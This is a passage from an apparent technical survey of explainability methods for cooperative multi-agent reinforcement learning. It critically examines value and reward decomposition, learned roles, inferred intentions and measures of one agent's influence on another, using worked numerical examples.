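Here Q is the list of all the agents' values, and each w is a list of learned weights. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Xu and colleagues identify the interactions by rewriting the fraction as a power series. The coefficient of Q₁Q₂, for example, represents the interaction between agents 1 and 2.

A power series cut off after a few terms is reliable only near the point it is expanded around. For example, the first three terms of the series for 1/(1 + x) are 1 − x + x². They give 0.91 at x = 0.1, where the true value is about 0.909, but 7 at x = 3, where the true value is 0.25. The paper's proof guarantees a close match only for small Q-values, so the coefficients may describe the mixture badly when the Q-values are large.

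The evidence is again a few selected frames. In a StarCraft battle of five against six, two pairs of agents that fired at the same enemy had contributions of 3.884 and 3.339. An agent that withdrew at low health had a contribution of 0.552, and Xu and colleagues conclude that it wasn't contributing. But they also say it withdrew to avoid being eliminated, and a surviving unit can shoot again later. The numbers match what a viewer would guess from the picture, so they only weakly support a method meant to reveal what viewers can't see.

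Xu and colleagues also report that their agents' Q-values are less alike than those of VDN and QMIX agents. They measure this with cosine similarity, which is how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and interpret a value close to 1 as uniform preferences. But two agents with Q-values of (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a similarity of 0.995 and prefer opposite actions. Adding a constant to all of an agent's Q-values can also change the similarity without changing the agent's choices. Summing the agents' values, as VDN does, leaves these constants undetermined, because adding a constant to one agent's values and subtracting it from another's doesn't change the sum.

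Other recent methods use concepts, which are intermediate quantities meant to correspond to ideas people recognize. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bases the agents' credits on cooperation concepts and lets a person change a concept in the trained model to find out which ones are wrong. This is a stronger check than matching numbers to a picture because it tests what the calculation depends on. But if the concept affects only the team's value, changing it doesn't show how an agent chooses its action. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) puts concepts inside each agent's own value. It reports better returns in foraging, which is evidence of good performance, but it leaves QMIX's mixing network unchanged, so the division among agents has the same limits as before.

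*COSAC* (2026) is more explicit about what its numbers mean. It records a batch of runs, marks which action each agent took, and fits an additive model to the team's reward by linear regression. The paper describes the result as the best additive approximation for the behavior in the batch, which also correctly describes the 7, 3, 3 and −1. The regression slightly penalizes large values, so in the button game it would produce the equal division between the agents, which is a sensible convention but not one the data require.

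Teams of language models may fit these assumptions even less well. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) argues that monotone mixtures are hard to justify for such teams because the effect of a message depends heavily on context. For instance, a confident correction helps a partner who is wrong but harms one who is right.

### Reward decomposition

Dividing value among goals is on firmer ground, because the designer has already divided the reward. The total reward is a sum of types, and so is the Q-value:

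R = Σ R_c and Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here c indexes the types of reward, and Q_c is the future reward of type c that the agent can expect after action a. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), researchers first split rewards this way to speed up learning. In 2019, Juozapaitis and colleagues turned this split into a method of explanation.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves that the parts add up exactly to the total value, provided they all describe the same policy. Algorithms that update each part separately can violate this condition. Suppose the agent will next choose between a route worth 10 in rescues and 0 in safety and a route worth 0 in rescues and 8 in safety. If the rescue part is calculated for the first route and the safety part for the second, they add up to 18, although neither route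 is worth more than 10.

The separate Q-values are more informative than the list of rewards. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play Pac-Man with 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a ghost. An agent with no special weighting concentrated on normal pills, the least valuable item, because the maze is full of them. They also used HIGHLIGHTS to choose the situations in which to show the separate Q-values as bars.

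To explain why an agent prefers action a to action b, Juozapaitis and colleagues take the difference for each type of reward, which they call the reward difference explanation:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, b)

Suppose a rescue team must decide whether to go straight to the victim or fight the fire first:

| Type of reward | Victim first | Fire first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Victim rescued** | 16 | 11 | +5 |
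| **Travel time** | −2 | −6 | +4 |
| **Battery** | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| **Fire damage** | −8 | −2 | −6 |
| **Collisions** | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| **Total** | 3 | 0 | +3 |

The team goes to the victim first because the total is higher by 3. A reader can follow five reasons but not twenty, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*, Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues (2024) restate it in two parts.

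The first part is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. The disadvantages add up to 6 + 1 = 7. No single advantage is larger than that, but the rescue and the travel time add up to 5 + 4 = 9, so they form the set and the battery is left out.

The second part is the smallest set of disadvantages that shows why all of those advantages were necessary. Without the smallest advantage, travel time, the total falls to 9 − 4 = 5, which the fire damage alone exceeds at 6. The explanation is then: "The team goes to the victim first because this improves the chance of a rescue and saves travel time, which together outweigh the extra fire damage."

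### Agents and goals together

For a team, the two divisions can be combined, so that each agent has a separate value for each type of reward:

Q_team = Σᵢ Σ_c Q_{i,c}

For the decision above, the differences might divide among three robots as follows. The table leaves out the battery and collisions, which cancel each other:

| | Victim rescued | Travel time | Fire damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
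| **Robot I** | +4 | +1 | −1 | +4 |
| **Robot II** | 0 | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| **Robot III** | +1 | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| **Team** | +5 | +4 | −6 | +3 |

The bottom row is more trustworthy than the robots' rows because it follows from the rewards the designer defined, while the robots' rows depend on how training happened to divide the value. Robots I and III can only carry out the rescue together, so crediting +4 to robot I and +1 to robot III fits the team's reward no better than the reverse. With the reverse division, the largest single reason for the choice would belong to robot III instead of robot I, although the team and its decision would be the same.

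Iturria-Rivera and colleagues built this combination. Their three agents set the data rates of an augmented-reality, a virtual-reality and a cloud-gaming connection in a simulated 5G network. The agents are rewarded for low delay, successful packet delivery and a high data rate. They were trained with versions of VDN, QMIX and a third method, QTRAN, that keep a separate value for each agent and each type of reward, nine in all.

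The team's reward for each type is the lowest score among the three agents. If their delay scores are 0.25, 1 and 1, the team receives 0.25, and the second agent can't raise that by reducing its own delay. Its value for delay therefore doesn't measure its own performance on delay. Either robot can put out the fire alone, whereas a high reward here requires all three agents to score well, but an additive reading has the same problem in both cases.

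Packet delivery had the highest average Q-value in every case but one, and Iturria-Rivera and colleagues conclude that it matters most to the agents' decisions. The size of a Q-value doesn't show this, because a goal affects the choice only through how much its Q-value differs between settings. If delivery is worth 20 under both of two settings while delay is worth 3 under one and 1 under the other, the choice depends entirely on delay.

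They do calculate differences, with a variant for settings such as data rates that can go up or down. It compares the highest Q-value of each type with the average over all higher settings or all lower ones:

Δ_c = max Q_c − average Q_c over the higher (or lower) settings

They found that the differences were all positive, and took this to mean that the chosen setting was better in every respect. But the formula as written can never give a negative result, since a maximum is never below an average. The highest values for delay and for data rate may also belong to different settings, in which case the agent can't have both. Because the differences can't be negative, the method hides the trade-offs that reward decomposition is supposed to reveal. It does make sense, though, that delay mattered more in the comparison with higher data rates and that data rate mattered more in the comparison with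 lower ones.

Even an accurate breakdown can explain a preference only in terms of the reward types the designer chose. If the designer of the rescue team had combined the rescue and the travel time into one type called "mission", its difference would be +9 and the minimal explanation would have a single reason, although the robots would behave exactly as before. A habit that earns no reward, such as always passing on the left, has no column of its own. When robot I waits for robot III, the breakdown may show a higher expected reward for rescuing the victim, but it won't show that robot I is waiting for a partner.

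## Roles and intentions

"Robot I is waiting for a partner" describes a robot's intention, and "Robot I is the scout" describes its role in the team. Observers naturally use such descriptions, and true ones help them predict what the robot will do next. But observers can also easily apply them to behavior that doesn't support them.

### Role, identity, body and task

A role is a stable pattern of behavior that one agent keeps for a time and that differs from its teammates' patterns. It is easy to confuse with other facts about the agent:

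| | Example | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Robot II | Nothing |
| **Body** | Ground robot | Rebuilding the robot |
| **Current task** | Clearing this obstacle | Finishing the job |
| **Role** | Going ahead to clear the way for the others | The team dividing its work differently |

An observer can test by experiment whether a role depends on a robot's identity, position or body. Suppose robots II and III have identical bodies and start on opposite sides of a building, and robot II always goes ahead. If they trade starting places and robot II still goes ahead, the role adds no information beyond the robot's number. If robot III now goes ahead, the team assigns the role by position. If every ground robot clears obstacles while every aerial robot scouts, "clearer" and "scout" are just other names for the two kinds of body.

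### ROMA: roles as learned variables

Designers of early multi-agent systems defined the agents' roles in advance. In *ROMA* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2020), the agents learn their roles instead. One network takes an agent's current observation and chooses, with some randomness, a role, represented as a point in a three-dimensional space. Another network turns that point into the parameters of the agent's policy, so agents at nearby points act alike.

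Nothing in this design makes the points meaningful, so training adds two penalties to the usual error in the Q-values:

L = L_Q + λ₁ L_identifiable + λ₂ L_specialized

The λs set the weight of each penalty. The identifiability penalty is small when the role that the network assigns from the current observation matches the one that another network infers from the agent's history as well. This discourages roles that flicker from step to step. The specialization penalty pushes every pair of agents i and j toward

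I(ρᵢ; τⱼ) + d(τᵢ, τⱼ) > 1

Here ρᵢ is agent i's role and τ is an agent's history. I measures how much j's history reveals about i's role, and d is a learned measure of how differently the two agents behave. Both are scaled from 0 to 1. The pair must therefore have similar roles or different behavior. For example, if I is 0.3, d must exceed 0.7. Training also keeps d small where possible, to avoid needless distinctions.

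ROMA did better than QMIX and four other algorithms on StarCraft maps. On one map, the team has a flying medic, two heavy infantry units and seven light ones. Early in training the roles were random. After six million steps the medic's role had separated from the rest, and the team began to win. The roles of the two kinds of infantry separated later. The final dissimilarity was about 0.96 between units of different types and 0.08 between units of the same type.

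These roles match the agents' bodies, which an observer can see without an explanation method. The figures also make the division look clearer than it is, because the scaling stretches the differences, however small, to fill the range from 0 to 1. They show which pairs differ more, but not whether the difference is large.

Another map gives better evidence of roles. One melee fighter walks ahead alone to set off the enemy's exploding units while its teammates hold back, and its role is far from theirs, even those of the same unit type. In a battle between ten identical marines and eleven enemies, the roles varied with position at step 1, remaining health at step 8, and both at step 19. The healthiest marines moved forward to draw fire, which is a real division of labor, although it changes quickly. But the dead marines also formed a cluster, so a cluster may only mean that its agents are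 in the same condition.

The training objective helped create these roles. Without the two penalties, the team with the medic never won a battle, so the penalties changed how the agents behaved as well as how the network labeled them. The roles can accurately describe a ROMA team, but an observer can't use them to find out which roles exist in a team already trained with QMIX.

### RODE: roles as sets of actions

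In RODE, a role limits what an agent can do. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *RODE*, define a role as a sub-task together with a policy for it, and give each role its own subset of the actions. They first train a network to predict what each action will lead to, by minimizing

‖predicted o′ − o′‖² + 10 (predicted r − r)²

where o′ is the agent's next observation and r is the team's reward. To make these predictions, the network represents each action as a list of 20 numbers, and actions with similar effects get similar lists. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the actions, and each group becomes a role. On most maps, every agent picks a role every five steps and can use only that role's actions until the next choice.

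On a map where six fighters face 24 weaker enemies, the method grouped actions into moves toward the enemy, moves away from it, and attacks. All six fighters began in the same movement role, which took them to the edge of the map, where the enemy couldn't surround them. One later drew off most of the enemies and died, and the others won by alternating between retreating and attacking.

RODE had the best results on 10 of the 14 StarCraft benchmark maps, including all nine harder ones. It did no better than QMIX when it used random subsets of actions, so its advantage depended on grouping actions by effect.

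Wang and colleagues set the number of roles by hand (two, three or five, depending on the enemies), and the method fixes the groups after 50,000 steps of a training run that usually lasts two million, before the team has learned to fight well. The team learns when to use each role but doesn't choose the list of roles. Fixed roles make the labels dependable in one respect, since an agent in a retreat role can't attack until it next chooses a role. But an agent in the attack role on this map still has 24 possible targets. And when all six fighters have the same role, the label describes a phase of the battle instead of a division of labor.

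### Later role learning

Goel, Omama and colleagues (2025), in *R3DM*, point out a weakness in deriving roles from the past. If two drones start with similar views of two fires, they get the same role and fly to the same fire. Their method therefore rewards agents for futures that depend on their roles. Part of the reward is the difference between an agent's action probabilities under its own role and the average of its probabilities under all the agents' roles:

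D( π(· | τ, own role) ‖ average over roles of π(· | τ, role) )

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Another part rewards roles that help predict what the agent will observe next. Win rates in StarCraft rose by up to 20 percent over earlier methods. These roles are useful for prediction, but they are the most clearly imposed, because the agents are rewarded for making their roles matter.

*A Cooperation Graph Approach for Multiagent Sparse Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes the division of labor explicit with a graph that assigns agents to clusters and clusters to targets. An observer can see which agents are working together and on what, and an operator can take over by redrawing the connections. *ExRole* (2026) groups the past behavior of language-model agents into roles, and trains the groups to predict an agent's next action and the final result. An observer must predict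 the same things in forward prediction. The paper notes that the names of its roles are interpretations of clusters. Such names can easily be wrong. The RODE paper's case study, for example, identifies role 0 as the retreat in one passage and role 2 in another.

### Comparing a team with a written organization

In *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025) start from roles that people write down. In a cooking game, for example, the roles are chef, assistant and server. Each role is a set of rules that determines which actions an agent may take, given a history and an observation. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how strictly the rules apply, and agents can also earn bonuses for reaching specified goals.

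After training, a separate analysis looks for roles in recorded behavior. It treats agents as having the same role if their histories contain a long common sequence, and looks for goals in situations that successful runs have in common. It then measures "organizational fit", or how closely the agents' behavior matches the roles and goals it has inferred:

| | Without specified roles | With specified roles |
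|---|---|---|
| **Predator-prey** | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| **Cooking** | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| **Warehouse** | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| **Network defense** | 0.45 | 0.83 |

(The paper describes the first row as a 44 percent increase, but the fit doubled. The difference is 0.44.)

Because this analysis also works on teams that trained without roles, it comes closer than ROMA or RODE to finding roles in existing behavior. But it measures how well behavior fits roles inferred from that same behavior, so a high score mainly shows that the behavior is regular. The blind StarCraft teams that repeated memorized moves would probably score well. A separate score, between 0.76 and 0.89, compares the inferred roles with the specified ones and is better evidence that the agents follow the specification. The rate of rule violations fell to zero under the strictest setting, but that setting guarantees this by removing forbidden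 actions. The analysis also needs manual tuning, including the removal of spurious roles.

### Decisions that pass through named concepts

Another way to make an agent's part in the team readable is to build its policy around concepts that people can name, such as a teammate's position. Grupen's thesis, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), splits the policy in two:

π(a | o) = π_act(a | f(o))

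The function f estimates the concepts from the observation o, and π_act chooses the action from those estimates alone. If two agents collide, an observer can check whether either one misestimated the other's position. If both estimates were right, the collision had another cause. For example, each agent may have learned to expect the other to give way, and there may be no concept that represents this expectation.

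In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zabounidis and colleagues let an expert correct a wrong concept while the agents are running. Their policies did better than standard ones in simulated and real-robot games of tag, with up to five robots on each side. Their design also allows an extra channel for information that the concepts leave out, but when this channel is used, the concepts no longer account for the whole decision.

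### Intentions in a policy graph

An intention here is a goal whose pursuit predicts an agent's later behavior. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) estimate intentions from recordings, without access to the agent's network or rewards. They build on policy graphs, which are abstractions of a single agent's behavior. Domenech i Vila and colleagues had earlier used such graphs to explain agents in cooperative teams, but their explanations listed only the conditions under which an agent acts, not the purpose of the action.

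The observer supplies a possible goal, called a desire, which consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that would fulfill the goal there. For a cook, the desire to serve soup means using the serving counter while standing at it with soup. The intention in state s is the probability that the agent will go on to fulfill the desire:

I_d(s) = Σ P(path) × P(a_d | last state of the path)

The sum covers all paths from s to a state in S_d along which the agent has not already fulfilled the desire. Suppose that when the fire is out, robot I joins robot III beside the victim with probability 0.8, and otherwise never gets there. Once beside the victim, robot I rescues the victim with probability 0.9, and otherwise leaves for good. Robot I's intention to rescue is 0.9 when it is beside the victim and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 when the fire has just gone out.

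A threshold determines when a probability is high enough to call an intention. If each run lasts five steps and starts when the fire is out, robot I spends 20 percent of its time in that state and 16 percent beside the victim. Assume that it does nothing toward a rescue in the remaining time:

| Threshold | Time with an intention | Average chance of fulfillment |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 36% | 80% |
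| **0.8** | 16% | 90% |

A low threshold explains more of the behavior, and a high one makes the explanations more reliable.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested this in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, collect the soup in a dish and serve it. In one kitchen, with a threshold of 0.5, one cook had an intention 77 percent of the time and a 91 percent chance of fulfilling it. In a cramped kitchen, the cooks that specialized in serving had an intention only about 15 percent of the time, because they mostly seemed idle.

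The 91 percent is an average of probabilities calculated from the graph, not a count of what happened in new runs. This matters because intention scores can be good even when the graph leaves out something essential to the teamwork. When the researchers had copies of the agents act according to the graphs, one cook's copy earned nothing if the graph left out the partner's position, and matched the original almost exactly if the graph included it. Yet the intention scores for that cook hardly differed between the graphs.

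A cook that moved at random had an intention less than 0.1 percent of the time, but in those states it also had a high chance of fulfilling it. In a tight space, random moves may reach the goal sooner or later. The formula measures how likely an outcome is, and the layout or a partner can make an outcome likely even when the agent isn't pursuing it. Comparing an agent's result with that of a random agent in the same state would help separate the effect of the agent's pursuit from that of its circumstances.

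The method also answers "why" questions by calculating how much an action is expected to raise the intention. In one example, a cook's action had a 99 percent chance of an expected increase of just 0.01. Small numbers are to be expected because, until the agent can fulfill the desire directly, its intention in a state is the average of the intentions in the states that follow. An agent's actions therefore seem to further a goal less when it pursues that goal more consistently. If it always takes the same action in a state, the expected increase from that action is exactly zero.

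### Showing the future an agent expects

Another approach is to show where the agent is heading. Yau and colleagues, whose work Wai and colleagues summarize, project an agent's future path from its current observation and action. Researchers similarly probed the network of OpenAI Five, a team that played the video game Dota 2, to read its expected moves. Observers don't have to guess the right goal in advance to use a projected path, and they can check it by watching where the agent goes. But the projection doesn't show which parts of the path matter to the agent. If a robot's path leads through a doorway to a victim, an observer can't tell from the path whether the robot would find another way in if the door were shut.

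### Three hard cases

If robot A scouts and robot B carries for 50 steps, and they then trade roles for another 50, each scouts half the time and carries half the time when averaged over the run, so neither seems to have a role. The method of Soulé and colleagues assigns one fixed role to each agent and can't represent the swap. ROMA can represent it because it recalculates roles at every step, and RODE can do so within five steps. A policy graph can represent the swap only if its features record something that changes with it. Otherwise the graph merges the two halves and might give each robot a 50 percent intention to scout and a 50 percent intention to carry, even though one of those intentions is nearly certain at any moment.

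In one of the Overcooked runs, a cook stood idle because its partner kept passing onions instead of a dish. Both pots held finished soup, and only the partner could pass a dish over the counter. For about 80 steps the graph showed no intention, and the researchers found the reason only by looking at the states. Suppose the cook would serve the soup 95 percent of the time if it had a dish, but the partner passes one only 5 percent of the time. The intention is then 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05, the same as for a cook that gets every dish it needs but rarely serves. Reporting the two factors separately would show that the low value comes from the partner.

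*The team has a goal that no member represents.* In the same kitchen, the partner can't reach the pots or the serving counter, so its intention to serve soup is zero, although the team depends on its onions and dishes. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest adding desires such as placing an onion on the counter. That would explain the partner's moves, but not their purpose. An observer could instead define a desire for the pair that is fulfilled when either cook serves soup. The resulting prediction about the team could be accurate even if neither network represented serving soup together.

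### Does the agent have the intention?

People readily see purposes in moving objects. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, viewers described simple geometric shapes as if they were characters with motives. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues acknowledge this and treat an agent's desires as hypotheses for the observer to check against many recordings. They accept that attributing intentions to an agent may not be strictly correct, but defend it as practical. On this view, "the cook intends to serve soup" is a good statement if it helps the observer predict what the cook does.

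Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives For Direct Interpretability In Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for explaining agents by studying their trained networks directly. They suggest methods such as activation patching, which copies internal signals from one run into another to find out what they control. If replacing one signal made an agent playing a cook switch from serving soup to fetching onions, that would be a good reason to say that the network represents a goal.

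The difference matters most when conditions change. In the Overcooked run, the cook later stood holding soup while trying to pick up an onion from the counter. The researchers suggest that it had learned to keep the counter clear, because onions there leave no room for dishes. This explanation is plausible, but they devised it afterwards for a single episode. If it is right, a cook holding soup will get stuck whenever there are onions in that place and will serve normally when the counter is clear. Both predictions are easy to test in the simulator. If they hold, researchers would be justified in using the explanation to anticipate the cook's behavior. To claim that the cook has a goal of keeping the counter clear, they would also have to rule out a simpler habit, such as reaching for any onion in front of the cook.

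## Which agent influences which

The idle cook in Overcooked was waiting for a dish from its partner, so an explanation of that cook alone would miss the cause. Researchers have developed several measures of how one agent's actions affect its teammates and the team's results, but "influence" means something different in each.

Suppose robot II leaves a fire before it is out. Robot I, which was about to clear the obstacle, waits instead, and the team loses the 10 points for rescuing the victim. An observer could ask three questions:

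- **How much did robot II's action change the team's reward?** It cost 10 points.
- **How much did it change a teammate's behavior?** Robot I waited instead of clearing the obstacle.
- **Through whom did the loss come about?** If nobody can clear the obstacle while the fire burns, the loss came from the fire itself. Robot I's waiting made no difference, even though robot II caused it.

### Effect on the team's reward

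The most direct measure replaces one agent's action with a default action and compares the rewards. Researchers who train teams call the result a difference reward:

Dᵢ = r(s, a) − r(s, a with agent i's action replaced)

If both agents press in the button game and the default action is to wait, each agent's difference reward is 10 − 0 = 10. The calculation usually requires a simulator that can replay the same moment, and someone has to choose a sensible default.

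Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, avoid both requirements with a training method called COMA. It uses a critic, a network that learns to estimate the team's Q-value for any joint action. COMA compares the chosen action with the average over everything the agent might have done, while its teammates' actions stay the same:

Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q(s, a with a′ᵢ)

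The sum runs over agent i's possible actions a′ᵢ, weighted by how likely its policy is to choose each one. When both agents press in the button game, agent 1's score depends on how often it normally presses:

| Agent 1's probability of pressing | Average it is compared with | Score for pressing |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 5 | 5 |
| **90%** | 9 | 1 |
| **100%** | 10 | 0 |

This suits training, because an agent that always presses has nothing left to correct. On a StarCraft map with five marines, COMA teams won 81 percent of battles, compared with 71 percent for a version with an ordinary baseline. The score is misleading as an explanation, because a perfectly reliable agent gets zero even if the team would lose everything without it. To learn how much the team depends on an agent, an observer needs a comparison with a fixed alternative, such as the robot being switched off.

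EMAI, the method in *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, compares an agent's actions with random ones. It works on a finished team without access to the agents' networks. For each agent, EMAI trains a second agent that decides at every step whether to randomize the first one's action. These masking agents learn together to minimize

| J(original) − J(masked) |

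where J is the team's expected total reward. They also receive a small bonus for each action they randomize, so they learn to randomize as much as they can at the least cost. An agent counts as important at a given moment if its masking agent is unlikely to randomize its action.

The researchers tested EMAI on seven tasks in StarCraft, simulated football and navigation. At each step, they randomized the action of the agent that EMAI ranked highest, then compared the change in reward with the change from randomizing an agent picked by chance:

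score = | R_top − R_original | / | R_chance − R_original |

For example, if a team normally earns 20, but earns 14 when the top-ranked agent acts randomly and 17 when a randomly picked agent does, the score is the first loss divided by the second, or 6 / 3 = 2. EMAI had the highest score on every task, beating three other methods by 11 to 118 percent. One of those methods ranked agents by the per-agent values learned in training. In a battle of 27 marines against 30, the other methods scored close to 1 or below it, so their rankings were little better than chance.

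This test favors EMAI, which learned from the effects of random actions. Two other tests are more independent of that training. In the first, the researchers added noise to the top-ranked agent's observations. In a StarCraft task with eight marines, this lowered the team's score by 1.43 points with EMAI's ranking and by at most 0.53 with the others. In the second, they replaced some of the top-ranked agent's actions with ones from high-scoring runs. In a football counterattack, this raised the score by 1.44 points with EMAI's ranking and by at most 0.07 with the others.

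EMAI's ranking shows how much harm an agent could do by acting randomly, which may differ from how much it contributes. A robot parked beside a doorway might rank high because random moves would block the way, even though it only stays put. The ranking would help an operator decide which robot to protect from faults but would be a poor guide to which one does the most work.

MAGIC-MASK, described earlier, also randomizes actions, but it identifies important situations instead of important agents. In Pong, randomizing actions in the situations it selected reduced the reward by 15.1 percent, compared with 10.5 to 13.1 percent for other methods. Maliha and Hougen explain that a larger drop means a better selection, yet in the same passage they credit their method with the smallest drop. They also report a "fidelity between agents" of 0.92 in Pong, a measure of how similarly the agents behave.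 Each agent plays in its own copy of the game, so this number can't measure influence between them.

### Effect on a teammate's behavior

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much one agent's action changes what another is likely to do. For agents 1 and 2, the influence of action a₁ is

D( p(a₂ | a₁, s₂) ‖ p(a₂ | s₂) )

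Here s₂ is what agent 2 observes, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first distribution gives agent 2's behavior after agent 1's actual action. The second averages agent 2's behavior over all the actions agent 1 might have taken, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose agent 1 moves first in the button game and presses half the time. Agent 2 sees this and presses with probability 0.9 if agent 1 pressed and 0.1 if it waited. On average, agent 2 presses half the time, so the influence of a press is

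0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 0.37

Influence is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If agent 2 always copied agent 1, the influence would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Like COMA's score, this measure depends on what the agent normally does. If agent 1 presses 90 percent of the time, the results are very different, although agent 2 responds exactly as before:

| How often agent 1 presses | Influence of a press | Influence of a wait |
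|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| **90%** | 0.025 | 1.24 |

A low number can therefore mean that agent 2 ignores agent 1, or that agent 1 did what it usually does. Showing agent 2's two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, would be clearer and let an observer predict how agent 2 will respond.

The order of moves also matters. In the original button game, both agents choose simultaneously, so neither can respond to the other. Jaques and colleagues handle this in their basic version by having the influencing agents act first. In another version, each agent learns a model of its teammates and uses it to estimate its own effect on their next actions. Because the model can be wrong, they count influence only when the teammate is in view. *MAGIC* (2026), which is unrelated to MAGIC-MASK, measures influence beyond the next action by replacing an agent's action and comparing its teammates' predicted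 future states.

Both papers use influence as an extra reward in training, but researchers can also use it to find moments worth examining. In one of Jaques and colleagues' games, agents clean a river and collect apples. One agent trained with the influence reward moved only when it was going after an apple, so when it moved, a teammate could infer that there was an apple outside the teammate's own field of view. The influence was high at that moment, and the researchers worked out why by studying the agents' movements.

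Moments of high influence can be rare. When the agents could send messages, an agent's influence was above its own average in fewer than 10 percent of steps. An observer would learn more from a list of those steps than from one average for the whole run. High influence isn't necessarily good for the team, since an agent can change a teammate's behavior by getting in its way.

### The route of an effect

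An agent's action can affect the result directly or by changing what other agents do. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) separate these two effects in a simulated hospital, where an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override it. Suppose the AI recommends treatment C and the patient dies. Treatment E might have saved the patient because it works better, or only because the clinician would have reacted differently to it.

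To measure the effect through the clinician, the method compares three versions of events:

1. **What happened:** the AI recommends C, and the patient dies.
2. **The alternative:** the AI recommends E. The method notes what the clinician does from then on.
3. **The mixture:** the AI recommends C and repeats all its later actions from the first version, but the clinician acts as in the second.

The effect through the clinician is the difference in outcome between the mixture and what actually happened. If the patient survives in the mixture, the change in the clinician's actions was enough by itself to save the patient.

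The comparison is fair only if chance events, such as how the patient's body responds, work the same way in all three versions. A record of one run doesn't show what the same luck would have produced after a different action. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore assume the random influences on different events are independent. They also assume noise monotonicity, which means that each event's possible outcomes have a fixed order, and increasing the hidden random number behind the event never moves the outcome backward in that order.

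The analysis covered 9,197 alternative actions, each of which would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. When the clinician's trust in the AI was set to 0.6 out of 1, nearly 40 percent of the AI's alternative actions had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician. When the clinician never overrode the AI, this effect was zero, as it should be. An older measure based on causal paths gave a positive value in the same case.

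Assuming the wrong order of outcomes could cause large errors in a test with six agents moving through a network, where the researchers knew the true causal model. They didn't know the right order for the hospital, but the results there held up under five other orders chosen at random.

In a follow-up, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divide the whole effect of an action into a part that travels through the agents' later actions and a part that travels through the state of the environment:

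total effect = effect through agents − reverse effect of the state

The reverse effect is how much the outcome would change if the agents reacted to the alternative action but the state didn't. In one failed treatment, a different decision by the clinician at step 10 would have led to success with a probability of 0.82. This total effect equals the effect through the agents (0.374) minus the reverse effect (−0.446).

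The effect through the AI and the effect through the clinician, measured separately, don't generally add up to the effect through both. In the experiments, the discrepancy was as large as 95 percent. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore use Shapley values to divide the joint effect. In the example, the AI's reactions account for 26.5 percent of the total effect. The researchers suggest that the clinician might bear only the other 73.5 percent of the blame, because a clinician can't always be expected to predict how the AI will respond.

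The method can miss the influence of an agent that only gives instructions. In another experiment, a language model directed two agents that delivered objects. When the researchers made one agent pick up a green object instead of a pink one, the language model sent it to the green delivery point. The language model's share of the effect was zero, because the method tests its contribution by changing its instructions while keeping the other agents' actions fixed. An observer asking why the agent went to the green point would want to know about the instruction.

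Calculating the shares also takes a lot of computation when there are many agents and steps. Triantafyllou and colleagues used only a few agents and a few dozen steps.

### Testing the measures on simple cases

The influence formula can give a positive value for two agents that only respond to the same signal. Suppose a bell rings half the time, and both agents press their buttons when they hear it and wait otherwise. In the recordings, agent 2 presses every time agent 1 does, but only half the time overall. The formula gives 0.69 nats for these frequencies, although neither agent affects the other. The blind StarCraft teams would look just as closely linked, because their agents share the time step as a signal.

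Researchers can settle this case in a simulator by ringing the bell and forcing agent 1 to wait. Agent 2 will press anyway. The formula also correctly gives zero if s₂ includes the bell. If agent 2 heard the bell earlier and remembers it, the calculation must also include its memory, as Jaques and colleagues point out.

When both robots spray the fire that either could put out alone, COMA and the difference reward give each robot zero credit, so the 10 points of reward have no apparent source. EMAI can be misleading in a different way. It may rank one robot as important and its identical partner as unimportant, because its masking agents can randomize one robot's actions without reducing the reward as long as they leave the other robot alone.

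*Two agents, both of which are needed.* In the button game, replacing either press with a wait loses all 10 points. Each agent therefore gets credit for 10, and the credits add up to 20, twice what the team earned. Replacing both presses costs less than replacing one, because the team gets 2 points when both wait:

| | Points lost by changing agent 1 | Points lost by changing agent 2 | Points lost by changing both |
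|---|---|---|---|
| **Fire that either can put out** | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| **Button game** | 10 | 10 | 8 |

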